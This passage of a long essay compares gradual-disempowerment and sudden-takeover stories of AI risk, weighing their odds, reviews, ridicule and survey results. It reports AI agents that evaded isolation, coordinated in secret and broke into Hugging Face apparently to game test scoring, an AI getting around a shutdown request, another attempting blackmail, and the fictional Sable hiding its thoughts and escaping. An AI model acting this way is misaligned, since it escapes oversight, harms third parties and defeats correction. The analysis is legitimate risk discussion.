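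The example also lost him readers before they had considered the chemistry. titotal reports that Émile Torres, a critic of the effective altruism movement, cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous". titotal's own conclusion, which took several thousand words to reach, was much narrower.

### What detail costs

The nanotechnology story requires the AI system to complete roughly five steps: design the proteins, get a firm to make them, get someone to mix them, build machines that work, and spread them without anyone stopping it. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is then about 33%, so a listener who finds every step likely should still think the whole story is unlikely.

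Yudkowsky's general claim can be more probable than his example because it allows for other routes. If an AI system had three unrelated routes to power, each with a 33% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 70%. If chemists ruled out one route, that chance would fall to about 55%. With ten such routes, ruling out one would lower the chance only from 98% to 97%.

In practice, though, the routes to takeover are rarely unrelated. The problem with carbon atoms affects only one of them, but the need for time and physical labour to run experiments also applies to engineered germs, new weapons and much else. Slow experiments are therefore a more serious problem for the takeover story than the difficulty with carbon atoms.

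Critics can easily abuse this kind of multiplication. They can make any story look unlikely by cutting it into smaller steps and still giving each one 80%, since ten steps would leave only 11%. Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which at 80% each would leave 26%, less than the nanotechnology story. But their argument doesn't require six separate things to go wrong, because the first two claims describe how society works today and another is only that AI would make an existing problem worse.

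Audiences may not calculate the odds. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1980s that people often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. Detail can therefore make a story more convincing to friendly listeners, though it can also give critics more claims to dispute.

Gradual stories avoid some of the improbability of a detailed story because many different events could lead to the same outcome. It doesn't matter which company automates first, or whether the software that replaces its managers comes from California or Shenzhen. But the scenario in Kulveit and colleagues' paper requires the economy, culture and the state all to stop serving people, since any one that kept working might correct the others. If each had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be only 12.5%.

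But the failures would have a common cause. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, describes conversations in which people keep moving the burden of protecting humans from one institution to the next. When he explains how humans might lose their economic power, they say the state will redistribute the money. When he explains why the state might stop listening to humans, they say democratic culture will prevent it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all the institutions are losing their reliance on humans at the same time.

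If the economy's failure raised the state's chance of failing to 80%, and the failure of both raised culture's chance to 90%, all three would fail 36% of the time. That is nearly three times the earlier figure, although even the tightest links could not raise it above 50%. The arithmetic therefore applies to gradual stories too, and the result depends on how tightly institutions are linked. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. The example is fair, but governments did eventually restrict smoking.

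The gradual story is harder to mock, however. The weak point in the nanotechnology story is a beaker full of killer machines, whereas the gradual story's is an abstract claim about how strongly labour markets and democratic accountability are connected.

### People would notice

People who were losing control of their own societies would surely notice, and some would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues mostly leave out this resistance. Both contain feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the decline, and ordinary people appear as onlookers while society moves towards disaster.

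History suggests that workers would resist. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees possible early signs of something similar today. Hollywood's writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI, campaigners have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

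People can also react before the damage is done. A healthy bank can collapse because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly transform politics before the AI arrives, a break he calls a "social singularity". He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost their jobs or their independence. Different countries would also take different paths. The European Union's social protections might soften the shock, and the Chinese government might control the technology more tightly. These differences make a uniform worldwide slide less likely, but the prospect is still worrying.

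Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they think much of its power comes from human usefulness, so it would weaken as machines took over. A strike, for example, hurts an employer because the employer needs the strikers' work. A government with advanced enough AI might also predict unrest and shut it down before it grew large enough to matter.

Duvenaud adds that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have with world wars. He expects politicians to promise voters that humans will stay in charge, then find that competition leaves them no workable way to keep the promise. Wiblin sees a tension in people losing their political power just when they have more free time than ever and AI systems to help them cause trouble. Duvenaud agrees, and says the state would crack down because of that trouble. A state can tolerate road-blocking protests while most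 people have jobs to go to, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of them are free all day. It would also have less reason to let people move about freely, because it would no longer need them at work.

The two sides are partly talking about different periods. The Luddites show that people notice and resist, but their direct impact was short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges. Kulveit and colleagues are most persuasive about a late stage, when the state can do without its citizens. Before then, people still have votes, wages and the ability to stop work, so resistance could succeed. A commenter under Kulveit's post argues that people are usually short-sighted but do sometimes weigh the consequences and act against their immediate incentives. Whether enough of them would do so in time depends partly on how urgent the danger seems, and gradual stories are supposed to convey little urgency.

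Jedlička's remedy would add riots, rival blocs and a government crackdown to the story, making it more realistic and much easier to picture. It would also give readers more specific steps to doubt, and a band of "anti-AI anarchists" would fit in a film.

### Slow change and old fears

Other critics accept that change will be gradual and find this reassuring. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that doing so won't require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

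Their case rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers may improve a method quickly, but companies must then turn it into products, and people must change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and the benefits barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Even where people adopt AI quickly, they may not use it much. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

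The delays give institutions time to learn. Chin treats the 2010 Flash Crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of successful regulation, because it led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading in an emergency. In the future they describe, controlling AI makes up a growing share of human work.

A defender of the gradual stories can accept most of this history. Institutions adapted to electricity while they still depended on human workers, voters and officials, and the worry is that AI will remove that dependence. A slow transition helps only if people remain able to use the extra time. Jobs controlling AI would not protect people either if the work resembles that of the inspector in Christiano's 2021 story, who visits a factory and has to ask another machine what the factory makes.

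Narayanan and Kapoor don't settle this point, and they say they are setting out a worldview, not answering every counterargument. They also offer it as the median outcome, not a certainty. The disagreement is about whether people can keep supervising systems that they understand less and less. A slow transition is safer if they can, but otherwise it only postpones the loss.

A related objection is that people have feared machines for centuries, yet machines have made them richer. This is the easiest attack on gradual stories to turn into mockery, because "Luddite" is already an insult. But it deserves some weight, since a long run of false alarms is a good reason to doubt the next one.

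Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and left people free to do more complicated work. Somebody still had to know when to use a calculator and what the answer meant. AI could take over that judgement too. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move again to tasks that machines don't yet do, including some that don't exist today. As machines make one kind of work cheap, the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

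But this gives people a livelihood only if there is still something others will pay them to do. Duvenaud grants that economic theory suggests there will always be some job for humans, but he thinks employers may find them too slow and unreliable to include in a production process built around machines. He also doubts that owning things would protect people enough. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet as he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer while the country grew far richer. If he is right, past optimism was correct about society as a whole but wrong about a group that had seemed very secure. We can't tell from the history of false alarms whether humanity would fare more like the country or the aristocracy.

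### Too vague to refute

A story without specific steps is also weak because critics may not know what would count against it. Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, where "doom" means the destruction of much of what humanity values. Yet he says he has no conclusive account of how people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth, and calls this "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story".

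Good news doesn't refute a gradual story, because in such a story people can grow richer while they lose influence. Kulveit complains about people who keep moving the burden from one institution to another, but his own side can be criticized for the same thing. If they answer every proposed remedy by saying that it only shifts the problem elsewhere, no example of a working institution will be enough to change their conclusion.

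The best reply is to say in advance what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares that go to labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Duvenaud mentions a planned "Gradual Disempowerment Index" that would track how much agency people are losing. Such measures could produce evidence against the theory. If machines did most of the work for 20 years and voters could still remove governments and force companies to change course, the claim that human influence depends on human labour would be hard to defend.

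The proposals make the theory more testable, but they don't make the story easier to tell, because an index is much less memorable than a physical object like a beaker.

### Answering, laughing and changing the subject

People who rebut an argument have at least listened to it, and they usually give its author something to work with. Kulveit and colleagues could respond to Jedlička by adding conflict to their account, and Yudkowsky could respond to titotal by choosing a different example. Calling something "patently ridiculous" gives the author nothing to fix except the phrase being ridiculed. Gradual stories can therefore do better than takeover stories without escaping criticism, as long as more of the criticism they draw responds to the argument.

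Kulveit has noticed that some people respond with what he calls a "flinch", rather than rebuttal or ridicule. A researcher nods along to the explanation of how humans could lose their economic role, then becomes absorbed in a technical detail, such as whether machines will ever outcompete humans at massage. Others treat the argument as a retelling of Christiano's story about systems that seek influence. Some say that future AI systems will solve the problem or that everyone is doomed anyway.

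This is one man's account of his own conversations, and a frustrated author may mistake an unpersuaded listener for an evasive one. Kulveit admits he doesn't know what is really going on, and someone replied under the post that people in other settings engage with the argument differently. But one commenter, who had not read the paper, recognised the reaction. They had heard similar arguments, thought them important and did not know how to refute them. They knew what to do about technical alignment but had no idea what to do about gradual disempowerment, and felt an impulse to dismiss the worry and get on with the work.

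## How the press and other readers have received each kind

Two takeover stories from 2025 drew many published reactions, which are easier to check than one researcher's memory of his conversations. The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the first, *AI 2027*, online in April. It describes in detail a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans. In its darker version, the AI outwits world leaders and destroys humanity.

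In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares followed with a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Three chapters of the book tell the story of Sable, an AI system that hides its thoughts from its engineers, escapes, recruits human helpers and releases engineered diseases. Sable then builds tiny machines as strong as diamond, and the oceans boil.

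### What the mocking reviews mock

Watkins (2025) spends much of his New Statesman review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, on Yudkowsky himself. He mentions the 661,619 words of Harry Potter fan fiction, the childhood cleverness and the rich admirers, and says that neither the man nor the book is serious. But he likes the story, and thinks the Sable chapters are the book's best. He doesn't claim to know whether AI will kill everyone, because he thinks Yudkowsky is really writing about his own fear of death. He comes closest to ridiculing the scenario when he compares the AI to Cthulhu, H. P. Lovecraft's unknowable monster, and to a God who is merely the most powerful superhero.

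Reviewers more often mocked the parables that open each chapter. In one of them, the gods of tigers, redwoods and smallpox compete for dominion and fail to see why the ape god thinks he has already won. In *The end is nigh*, a Spectator review, Ball (2025) wrote that these tales have "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". He noted that sceptics in them tend to scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. A Washington Post review, shortened in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, also mocked a parable in which alien birds discuss how many stones belong in a nest. The reviewer thought the parables sometimes read like gibberish and the authors sounded like "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored".

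Ball also mocks Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal that nuclear powers watch for dangerous AI research and attack any country that pursues it. Ball thinks this could easily start a nuclear war, "saving AI the job".

Some of the ridicule is about the takeover itself. Ball calls the book "third-rate sci-fi". Karpf's conversation with another critic is titled *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, a reference to the way chatbots work by predicting the next word, which makes them sound too feeble to kill anyone. A better scenario was unlikely to have won Karpf over, since he had read a "scathing" review in The Atlantic before he opened the book, and he describes posting live reactions to books he expects to hate as a hobby.

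Collier says she worries about superintelligent AI, but she jokes about the story too. In *More Was Possible*, she calls the diamond-strength machines a "Yudkowsky classic" and ends by describing the authors' beliefs as being as hard as diamond. The roboticist Rodney Brooks more bluntly told the reviewer who wrote The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* that the Sable story was "crap". He advised anyone chased by a killer robot to shut the door, because the robot wouldn't be able to open it.

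Many of these jokes don't depend on the devices, villains and familiar films that are supposed to make takeover stories easy to mock.

| What the critics mocked | Who mocked it | Would a gradual story offer the same target? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's fan fiction, personality and following | Watkins, Ball | Yes, if he wrote it |
| The parables | Ball, Las Vegas Review-Journal | Yes, if it had the same parables |
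| Military strikes to stop AI research | Ball | Only if its author wanted something as drastic |
| The AI as a monster or a deadly autocomplete | Watkins, Karpf | Less easily |
| Killer robots and diamond-strength machines | Brooks, Collier | Usually not |

A gradual story by the same authors, with the same birds and call for airstrikes, would probably have drawn many of the same jokes. The reviews support the claim about ridicule only in the last two rows.

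### Reviewers who argued, and reviewers who agreed

Many hostile reviewers did answer the argument. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* begins with the book's definition of intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer objects that this makes any sufficiently intelligent machine dangerous by definition. Google Maps, for example, can predict how long a commute will take without being able to clear the traffic. The reviewer argues that language models also only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and carry out plans are conventional software that engineers understand. This argument looked less reassuring after OpenAI's agents broke into another company in the summer of 2026.

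The same reviewer's second argument applies more to gradual stories than to the book. Nobody designed markets or fully understands them, yet they predict shortages, steer resources and have made people much richer. So people can live well with powerful systems that they didn't plan and can't fully explain. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a system must be dangerous because nobody understands it, but nothing in the review answers the gradual story. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that markets served people while those markets depended on human workers and customers.

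Collier's main complaint is that the book leaves out the step its argument depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. She thinks this makes sense only if AI leaps from below human level to far above it, an idea the book covers in two sentences. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people can learn from earlier systems and catch some of them misbehaving. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't rely on such a leap, and she disagrees.

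She also questions how the authors use evidence. They stress that developers now "grow" AI systems through training instead of writing them line by line, and say this is why the systems will have alien goals. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he still expected people to write AI by hand.

Ball noticed a similar gap. He credits Yudkowsky and Soares with a deft explanation of how current models work, but says they skip over how a far more advanced AI would come about and why every safeguard would fail. He thought their story was bad science fiction and their argument not well developed, but he still called the argument "certainly urgent."

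Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the case as open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are harsher in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, and they complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument to respond to. The charge in their title is that no evidence could count against these stories. Critics also bring that charge against gradual stories, so detail evidently doesn't protect a takeover story from it.

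Other reviewers agreed with the warning. The reviewer in the Spectator's World edition, where Brooks said "crap", himself called the book important and said humanity should err on the side of caution. He retold Sable's story in full, including the boiling oceans, and apparently didn't see it as a reason to dismiss the warning. Another *Book Review*, popular among people who already follow the subject, accepts the thesis if "probably" is added before "dies". Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book a needed wake-up call but "such a chore to read". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opens by dismissing the usual reflections on an author and a cultural moment, because "the only question that matters" about such a claim is whether it is correct.

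In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, cites two other verdicts to show the range of reactions to the book. The physicist Max Tegmark called it "the most important book of the decade", and the New York Times likened it to Scientology. Marcus places himself between them and advises readers neither to panic nor to dismiss it.

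Alexander, in *Book Review*, describes two camps within AI safety that disagree about tactics. The incrementalists think a moderate, careful message keeps universities, companies and governments willing to talk to them. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might rise up against AI if somebody stated the case plainly. Both camps say they believe their message and don't want to adjust it for publicity, but each also thinks its own message is the better publicity. The reviews don't settle the dispute, because professional critics are neither the officials whom the incrementalists want to reassure nor the public that MIRI hopes to rouse.

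### A story with a date in its title

*AI 2027* allows a rough check on how much of the mockery was about Yudkowsky, because it was presented as a forecast, without his parables about birds. On its page about media reactions and criticism, the AI Futures Project reports almost a million visitors within weeks, invitations from many podcasts, and memes about the team, which the team took as proof of its success.

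Critics of *AI 2027* mostly argued over what kind of writing it was. Inference Magazine's review suggests reading it either as a step-by-step forecast or as speculative fiction from inside the AI companies' intellectual world, and recommends both. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and thinks it persuades readers with storytelling technique when it should have done so with forecasting. He mostly applauds its aim, which he takes to be frightening people into action, but worries that the fear may end up harming the cause of AI safety.

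Marcus means "fiction" as a criticism, not a joke, though others could easily use the word as an insult. He also implicitly concedes that the story is vivid, because people only complain that a text relies on narrative technique when the technique works.

The scenario's details attracted popular journalists. The BBC used AI to make a video re-creation of it, and Kanchwala (2025), in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, promised readers "chilling footage of exactly how it will happen". Kanchwala takes the scenario literally, writing that the paper "predicts" that AI will go rogue in 2027 and destroy humanity by 2037. The next sentence, "Tall claims, right?", is the first hint of ridicule.

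A date also gives critics something to check. When Kokotajlo later decided that AI systems would take longer to learn to write software on their own, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Forecasters ought to revise their estimates when the evidence changes, but a reader who had taken 2027 as the date of the apocalypse might understandably find the delay funny. The same article mentions that the US vice-president, JD Vance, had apparently referred to the scenario in an interview. So the story had still reached the top of a government, despite its fiction-like detail, its alarming date and some mockery.

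### The gradual story in the news

Reporters have treated *Gradual Disempowerment* quite differently. The Decoder's 2025 article *Study warns* soberly summarises the paper's risks to the economy, culture and the state, and lists the proposed remedies. It describes gradual disempowerment as a "lesser-known" risk and includes the possibility of an existential catastrophe. The article has no jokes, but it also has no characters or invented example, and it would be hard to retell to a friend.

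In October 2026, more than a year and a half after the paper came out, CBS News could still call it "the AI doom scenario you've never heard of". CBS News starts the article with the digital assistants that companies keep releasing, then asks readers to imagine running Hammer Co.

The reporter seems to expect readers to misunderstand the danger. The reporter warns early on that it is "not just a threat to jobs", and soon afterwards explains that "gradual" doesn't mean the problem is far off, quoting Jay Chooi, who puts gradual disempowerment at the top of his list of worries and considers it as serious as engineered pandemics. Journalists don't usually correct an impression unless they think readers will form it. These two corrections closely match the claims that people mistake gradual stories for ordinary technology harm and find them less urgent. However, they show only one reporter's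 guess about the audience, not what the audience thought.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) shows how easily coverage can leave out the larger danger. It opens with workers' bargaining power and citizens' influence, and never mentions extinction or existential risk. It correctly stresses that the paper describes a scenario and offers no evidence that society has already lost control. It then turns to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies, which found that employees were supervising automated systems more and doing less manual operation, but found no consistent change in the skills they needed. Each statement is careful, but someone who read only this article would reasonably think the subject was changes at work.

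Sympathetic writers also have trouble picturing the process. In *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, the newsletter writer onepercentrule complains that people talk about AI as either a miraculous assistant or "an apocalyptic sovereign", and are much worse at describing "the long middle". The newsletter's own example is AES, a real power company where AI agents cut an audit from 14 days to an hour. The writer asks what becomes of the auditor, who may go on approving work without using any judgement. It is a good example, but a faster audit isn't frightening unless the reader imagines the consequences. The writer also uses the image of the frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

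In the interview that Homeland Security Newswire carried, the interviewer first asked Boudreaux what losing human agency would "actually look like" and did not ridicule the idea.

None of this coverage mocks the gradual story, and mockery of the paper is hard to find elsewhere in the press. This is consistent with the claim that gradual stories escape ridicule, but also with few people having noticed the paper.

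### Obscurity can look like immunity

Suppose journalists write 600 pieces about a takeover story and 60 of them mock it, while they write 30 about a gradual story and three of those mock it. The rate of mockery is 10% in both cases, but someone who judges by the number of jokes they remember will conclude that the takeover story is 20 times as ridiculous.

There are fewer than ten articles to weigh about the gradual disempowerment paper, too few to distinguish a story that people rarely mock from one that they mock fairly often. If each article had a 10% chance of mocking the story, independently of the others, five articles would contain no mockery about 59% of the time. Even if the chance were 50%, four articles in a row would be respectful one time in 16. Thirty respectful articles would be much better evidence that mockery is rare, since at a 10% rate that would happen only about 4%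 of the time.

Counting more articles would not fully fix the comparison, because different kinds of writers covered the two kinds of story. Book critics and columnists, whose readers enjoy harsh reviews, covered the takeover stories. The gradual paper went mostly to technology and business reporters, whose job was to explain what researchers had found. A news reporter might have summarized the MIRI book's argument just as politely, and a columnist could surely have mocked the gradual paper.

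Critics also have much less biographical material on Kulveit and his colleagues than on Yudkowsky, who has two decades of public writing behind him and, according to The Spectator, sometimes wears a glittering gold top hat. Kulveit's group also asks for milder things, such as better measurements, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what machines may decide alone. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher whom CBS News interviewed, wants "strategic friction", meaning deliberate steps at which a human has to stop and think, and that proposal isn't open to the charge of risking nuclear war.

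A fairer comparison would have one author publish both kinds of story, with remedies of similar severity, and send them to the same reviewers. The closest existing comparison is between the MIRI book and *AI 2027*, two takeover stories by different people. They drew noticeably different jokes, which suggests that the author and the format matter a good deal.

### Specialists misread the gradual story too

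Like journalists, readers of LessWrong had trouble keeping track of what a gradual story asserts when they discussed Christiano's *What failure looks like*, though many of them think about AI risk for a living. When one of them summarized the post and its comments, another reader replied that the AI systems in the first part "are NOT 'narrow' or 'non-agentic'". Christiano and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had already discussed the point elsewhere.

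Readers may mistake the first part of the post for a story about narrow systems, which can do only one kind of task, rather than agentic ones, which pursue goals by planning and acting. The mistake is easy to make because that part is about measures such as reported crime, and the more obviously dangerous systems, those that seek influence, don't appear until the second. If the systems in the first part were narrow, people could presumably notice a bad measure and replace it, but capable agents could plan around the people trying to correct them. So the misreading removes much of what makes the first part frightening, and leaves something close to a familiar complaint about targets in public services.

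The second part caused confusion in the other direction. The summary labelled it "failure by enemy action", which some readers took to mean human criminals misusing AI. Christiano meant that developers would create power-seeking systems by accident. Another reader thought "enemy" misdescribed a system that doesn't hate anyone but finds people in its way, and preferred Christiano's own phrase, "influence-seeking". The summary's author first defended the label as concrete, because the systems do turn on the people they have been working for, but later agreed that it was "very confusing" and promised to change it.

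Specialists noticed these errors because they had a long comment thread and the original author to consult, and newspaper readers usually have neither. However, the thread shows only that some expert readers misunderstood one rather abstract post. Nobody recorded how many others read it correctly and had no reason to comment. Takeover stories are also misread, as the coverage of *AI 2027* shows.

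### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August.

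METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Roughly 700 joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they did so mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

Both camps can cite this incident. Agents that secretly coordinate and break into a company sound like the opening of the Sable story, and it is now harder to laugh at the idea that an AI system might leave its test environment. But the agents seem to have been pursuing a score, which is closer to Christiano's account of machines that pursue a measure too well. The incident provides little evidence about the later steps of either story, because it involved no robots or new germs and no institution permanently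 lost its ability to act.

It is much less certain that the incident changed the tone of coverage. Fortune called it a "rogue AI attack" in an August headline, and the news agency AFP led with the number of agents that had coordinated. Neither headline mocked the idea, but both outlets were reporting something that had happened, and reporters don't normally mock such events. The 2025 book reviews are a poor comparison because they were criticism, not news.

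It is also unclear how seriously the press took rogue AI before the break-in, and a reporter who took it seriously in September 2026 might already have done so a year earlier. In August 2025, almost a year before the break-in, the subtitle of Wong (2025), *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, in The Atlantic, described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss". The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* had already discussed *AI 2027* alongside laboratory tests in which one AI system got around a shutdown request and another tried to blackmail an engineer. In 2026, however, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on and was using AI to plan children's birthday parties.

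Chooi told CBS News that "a lot of people" were talking about rogue AI hacking into data centres, which suggests that the subject was prominent by October. He did not mention Hugging Face or describe how people were talking about the subject. Reviews of a new takeover story by the same critics would be better evidence of a change in tone, but they would leave out ordinary listeners. Focus groups would be needed to learn how those listeners reacted to the break-in.

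## Surveys and message rankings

Surveys reach far more ordinary people than focus groups do, but pollsters rarely ask about a slow loss of control, and even more rarely ask about both a slow and a sudden one in the same questionnaire. Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, came closest to a direct comparison. In October 2025 its researchers recruited 403 people in the United States to rate 16 worries about AI. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports the results.

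### Seventh and thirteenth

Participants saw the worries one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). By average rating, "ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and the possible suffering of AI systems ranked last.

If gradual dangers failed to alarm people, the order should have been reversed. But a gap of six places may reflect a very small difference in average concern. Every worry except AI suffering averaged above 2, or "somewhat concerned". In *What's scaring people about AI?*, a shorter account of the study, Travis M. says the 12 worries between the top three and AI suffering "all clustered closely together". Many neighbours on the list have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, which show how far an average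 could be off because the study asked only a few hundred people.

Two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, however. If the answers about each worry had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, each average would have a margin of about 0.12 either way, and the intervals for two worries would overlap unless their averages were more than 0.23 apart. But the same people rated both worries, and those who rated one highly tended to rate the others highly too (the average correlation was 0.48). A test that compared each person's two answers could therefore detect a gap of about 0.12. Travis M. reports no such test for ceding control and superintelligence, so the order of the two is suggestive at best.

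The wording is a bigger problem. The researchers defined ceding control as "Automated AIs coming to control more and more functions and aspects of society", which would leave people with less say over decisions and the future. They defined superintelligence as a "hypothetical scenario" in which an AI far outdoes humans at every kind of thinking and becomes able to steer civilisation, perhaps harmfully. Only the second definition includes the word "hypothetical", and that alone may have led some people to rate superintelligence lower.

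About half the participants also read a longer description of each worry. The one about ceding control starts with advertising agencies, which now use AI to find out which advertisements work best. It moves on to the videos and posts people see on YouTube, TikTok and Twitter/X, and to the time they spend glued to their phones. It suggests only at the end that humans might have less and less control over their own lives and the future, and it describes no deaths or irreversible change.

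The longer description of superintelligence is much more dramatic. It describes a scenario with a billion AI systems, each smarter than any human. If their inventor told them to make as much money as possible, they would try to take over every resource on the planet and stop anyone from interfering. Losing control of them could end all life on Earth.

So the gradual danger got the higher rating despite its duller illustrations, but those illustrations were ordinary technology harms. A parent who said she was extremely concerned about ceding control may have been thinking about her son's phone. That would support the claim that people mistake gradual stories for ordinary trouble, and would also explain the higher rating. Nobody asked participants what they had pictured, so we can't tell from the ratings how many understood the larger danger.

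Several other worries on the list also appear in one or both kinds of story:

| Rank out of 16 | Worry | Where it appears in the stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation | Kasirzadeh's society, where fake videos have destroyed public trust |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation | Both of Christiano's stories about bad measures, and Kasirzadeh's |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Governments that no longer need their citizens |
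| 4 | Loss of jobs | The usual first step in losing economic power |
| 5 | Concentration of power | AI companies that spend their wealth on lobbying |
| 6 | Weaponised drones | Christiano's 2021 story, and some takeover stories |
| 7 | Ceding control to AIs | The central idea of every gradual story |
| 11 | Inequality | Kasirzadeh's world of 2040 |
| 13 | Superintelligence | The central idea of most takeover stories |

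People already worry about much of what happens in a gradual story, and they rated several of these things as more worrying than ceding control. But someone can fear unemployment and government surveillance without thinking that together they might leave people permanently powerless. About half of the variation in people's ratings also came from how concerned they were about AI overall.

### Longer descriptions, slightly more concern

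The researchers randomly assigned 200 participants to read only the short definitions and 203 to read the longer descriptions as well. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group on a scale from 0 to 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that the extra information "made no difference" and that making risks more vivid did not reliably increase concern.

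"No difference" is too strong a conclusion. Three-quarters of participants had an average rating above 2, and the median was 2.63. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about 0.9. With around 200 people in each group, the result would then be compatible with anything from a tiny fall in concern to a rise of about 0.3 points, which would be large enough to matter to a campaigner.

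A longer text isn't necessarily more vivid. The advertising agencies add information but no striking event or sympathetic person. The billion machines might have had more effect, but Travis M. gives only one average for all 16 worries. That average could easily hide a difference between them. If the extra text had made superintelligence more frightening but left ceding control unchanged, that would have supported the claim that gradual dangers are harder to picture.

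Travis M. suggests that many participants may already have made up their minds, since 300 of the 403 claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. They may also have already been so worried that a few more paragraphs could not worry them much more. Either explanation would make this a weak test of vividness. Researchers can test it better by deliberately varying how close and concrete a message feels.

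### The same danger in different words

Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens about 15 possible effects of AI, showing each person ten chosen at random. One was "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", which is close to the central idea of the gradual stories. 57% of respondents said they were "very concerned" about it, and another 23% were "somewhat concerned". Only deepfakes had a higher share of "very concerned" responses, at 63%.

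Forty-five percent were very concerned about the replacement of human jobs, which ranked eleventh out of 15. Clearer Thinking's participants had put jobs above ceding control. The two surveys used different samples, scales and dates, but the wording may also explain much of the change, because "oversight" sounds responsible and few people would want less of it. The margin of error was 3.8 points for the whole sample and somewhat larger for questions that only some people saw. Human oversight's one-point lead over political propaganda therefore means very little, but its 12-point lead over jobs is unlikely to be chance.

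Later in the same survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race. Only 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, so concern about human oversight was far more common than concern about extinction. This difference does not necessarily show that gradual stories are more alarming than takeover stories.

But YouGov compared an early stage, declining oversight, with an ending, extinction. The extinction question did not mention a cause, and either kind of story can end that way. Someone asked about declining oversight might think of an insurer that lets software reject claims, and could be very concerned about that without expecting anything worse. People also don't have to believe a long chain of predictions to be concerned about oversight, whereas many probably rate extinction low because they think it won't happen.

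A fairer survey would have both dangers end in a permanent loss of human control, so that they differed mainly in how it happened. Half the respondents could rate the possibility that people gradually hand decisions to AI until they can never take them back, and the other half could rate the possibility that an AI system seizes control permanently. Neither YouGov nor Clearer Thinking asked anything like this.

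### Choosing the best and worst message

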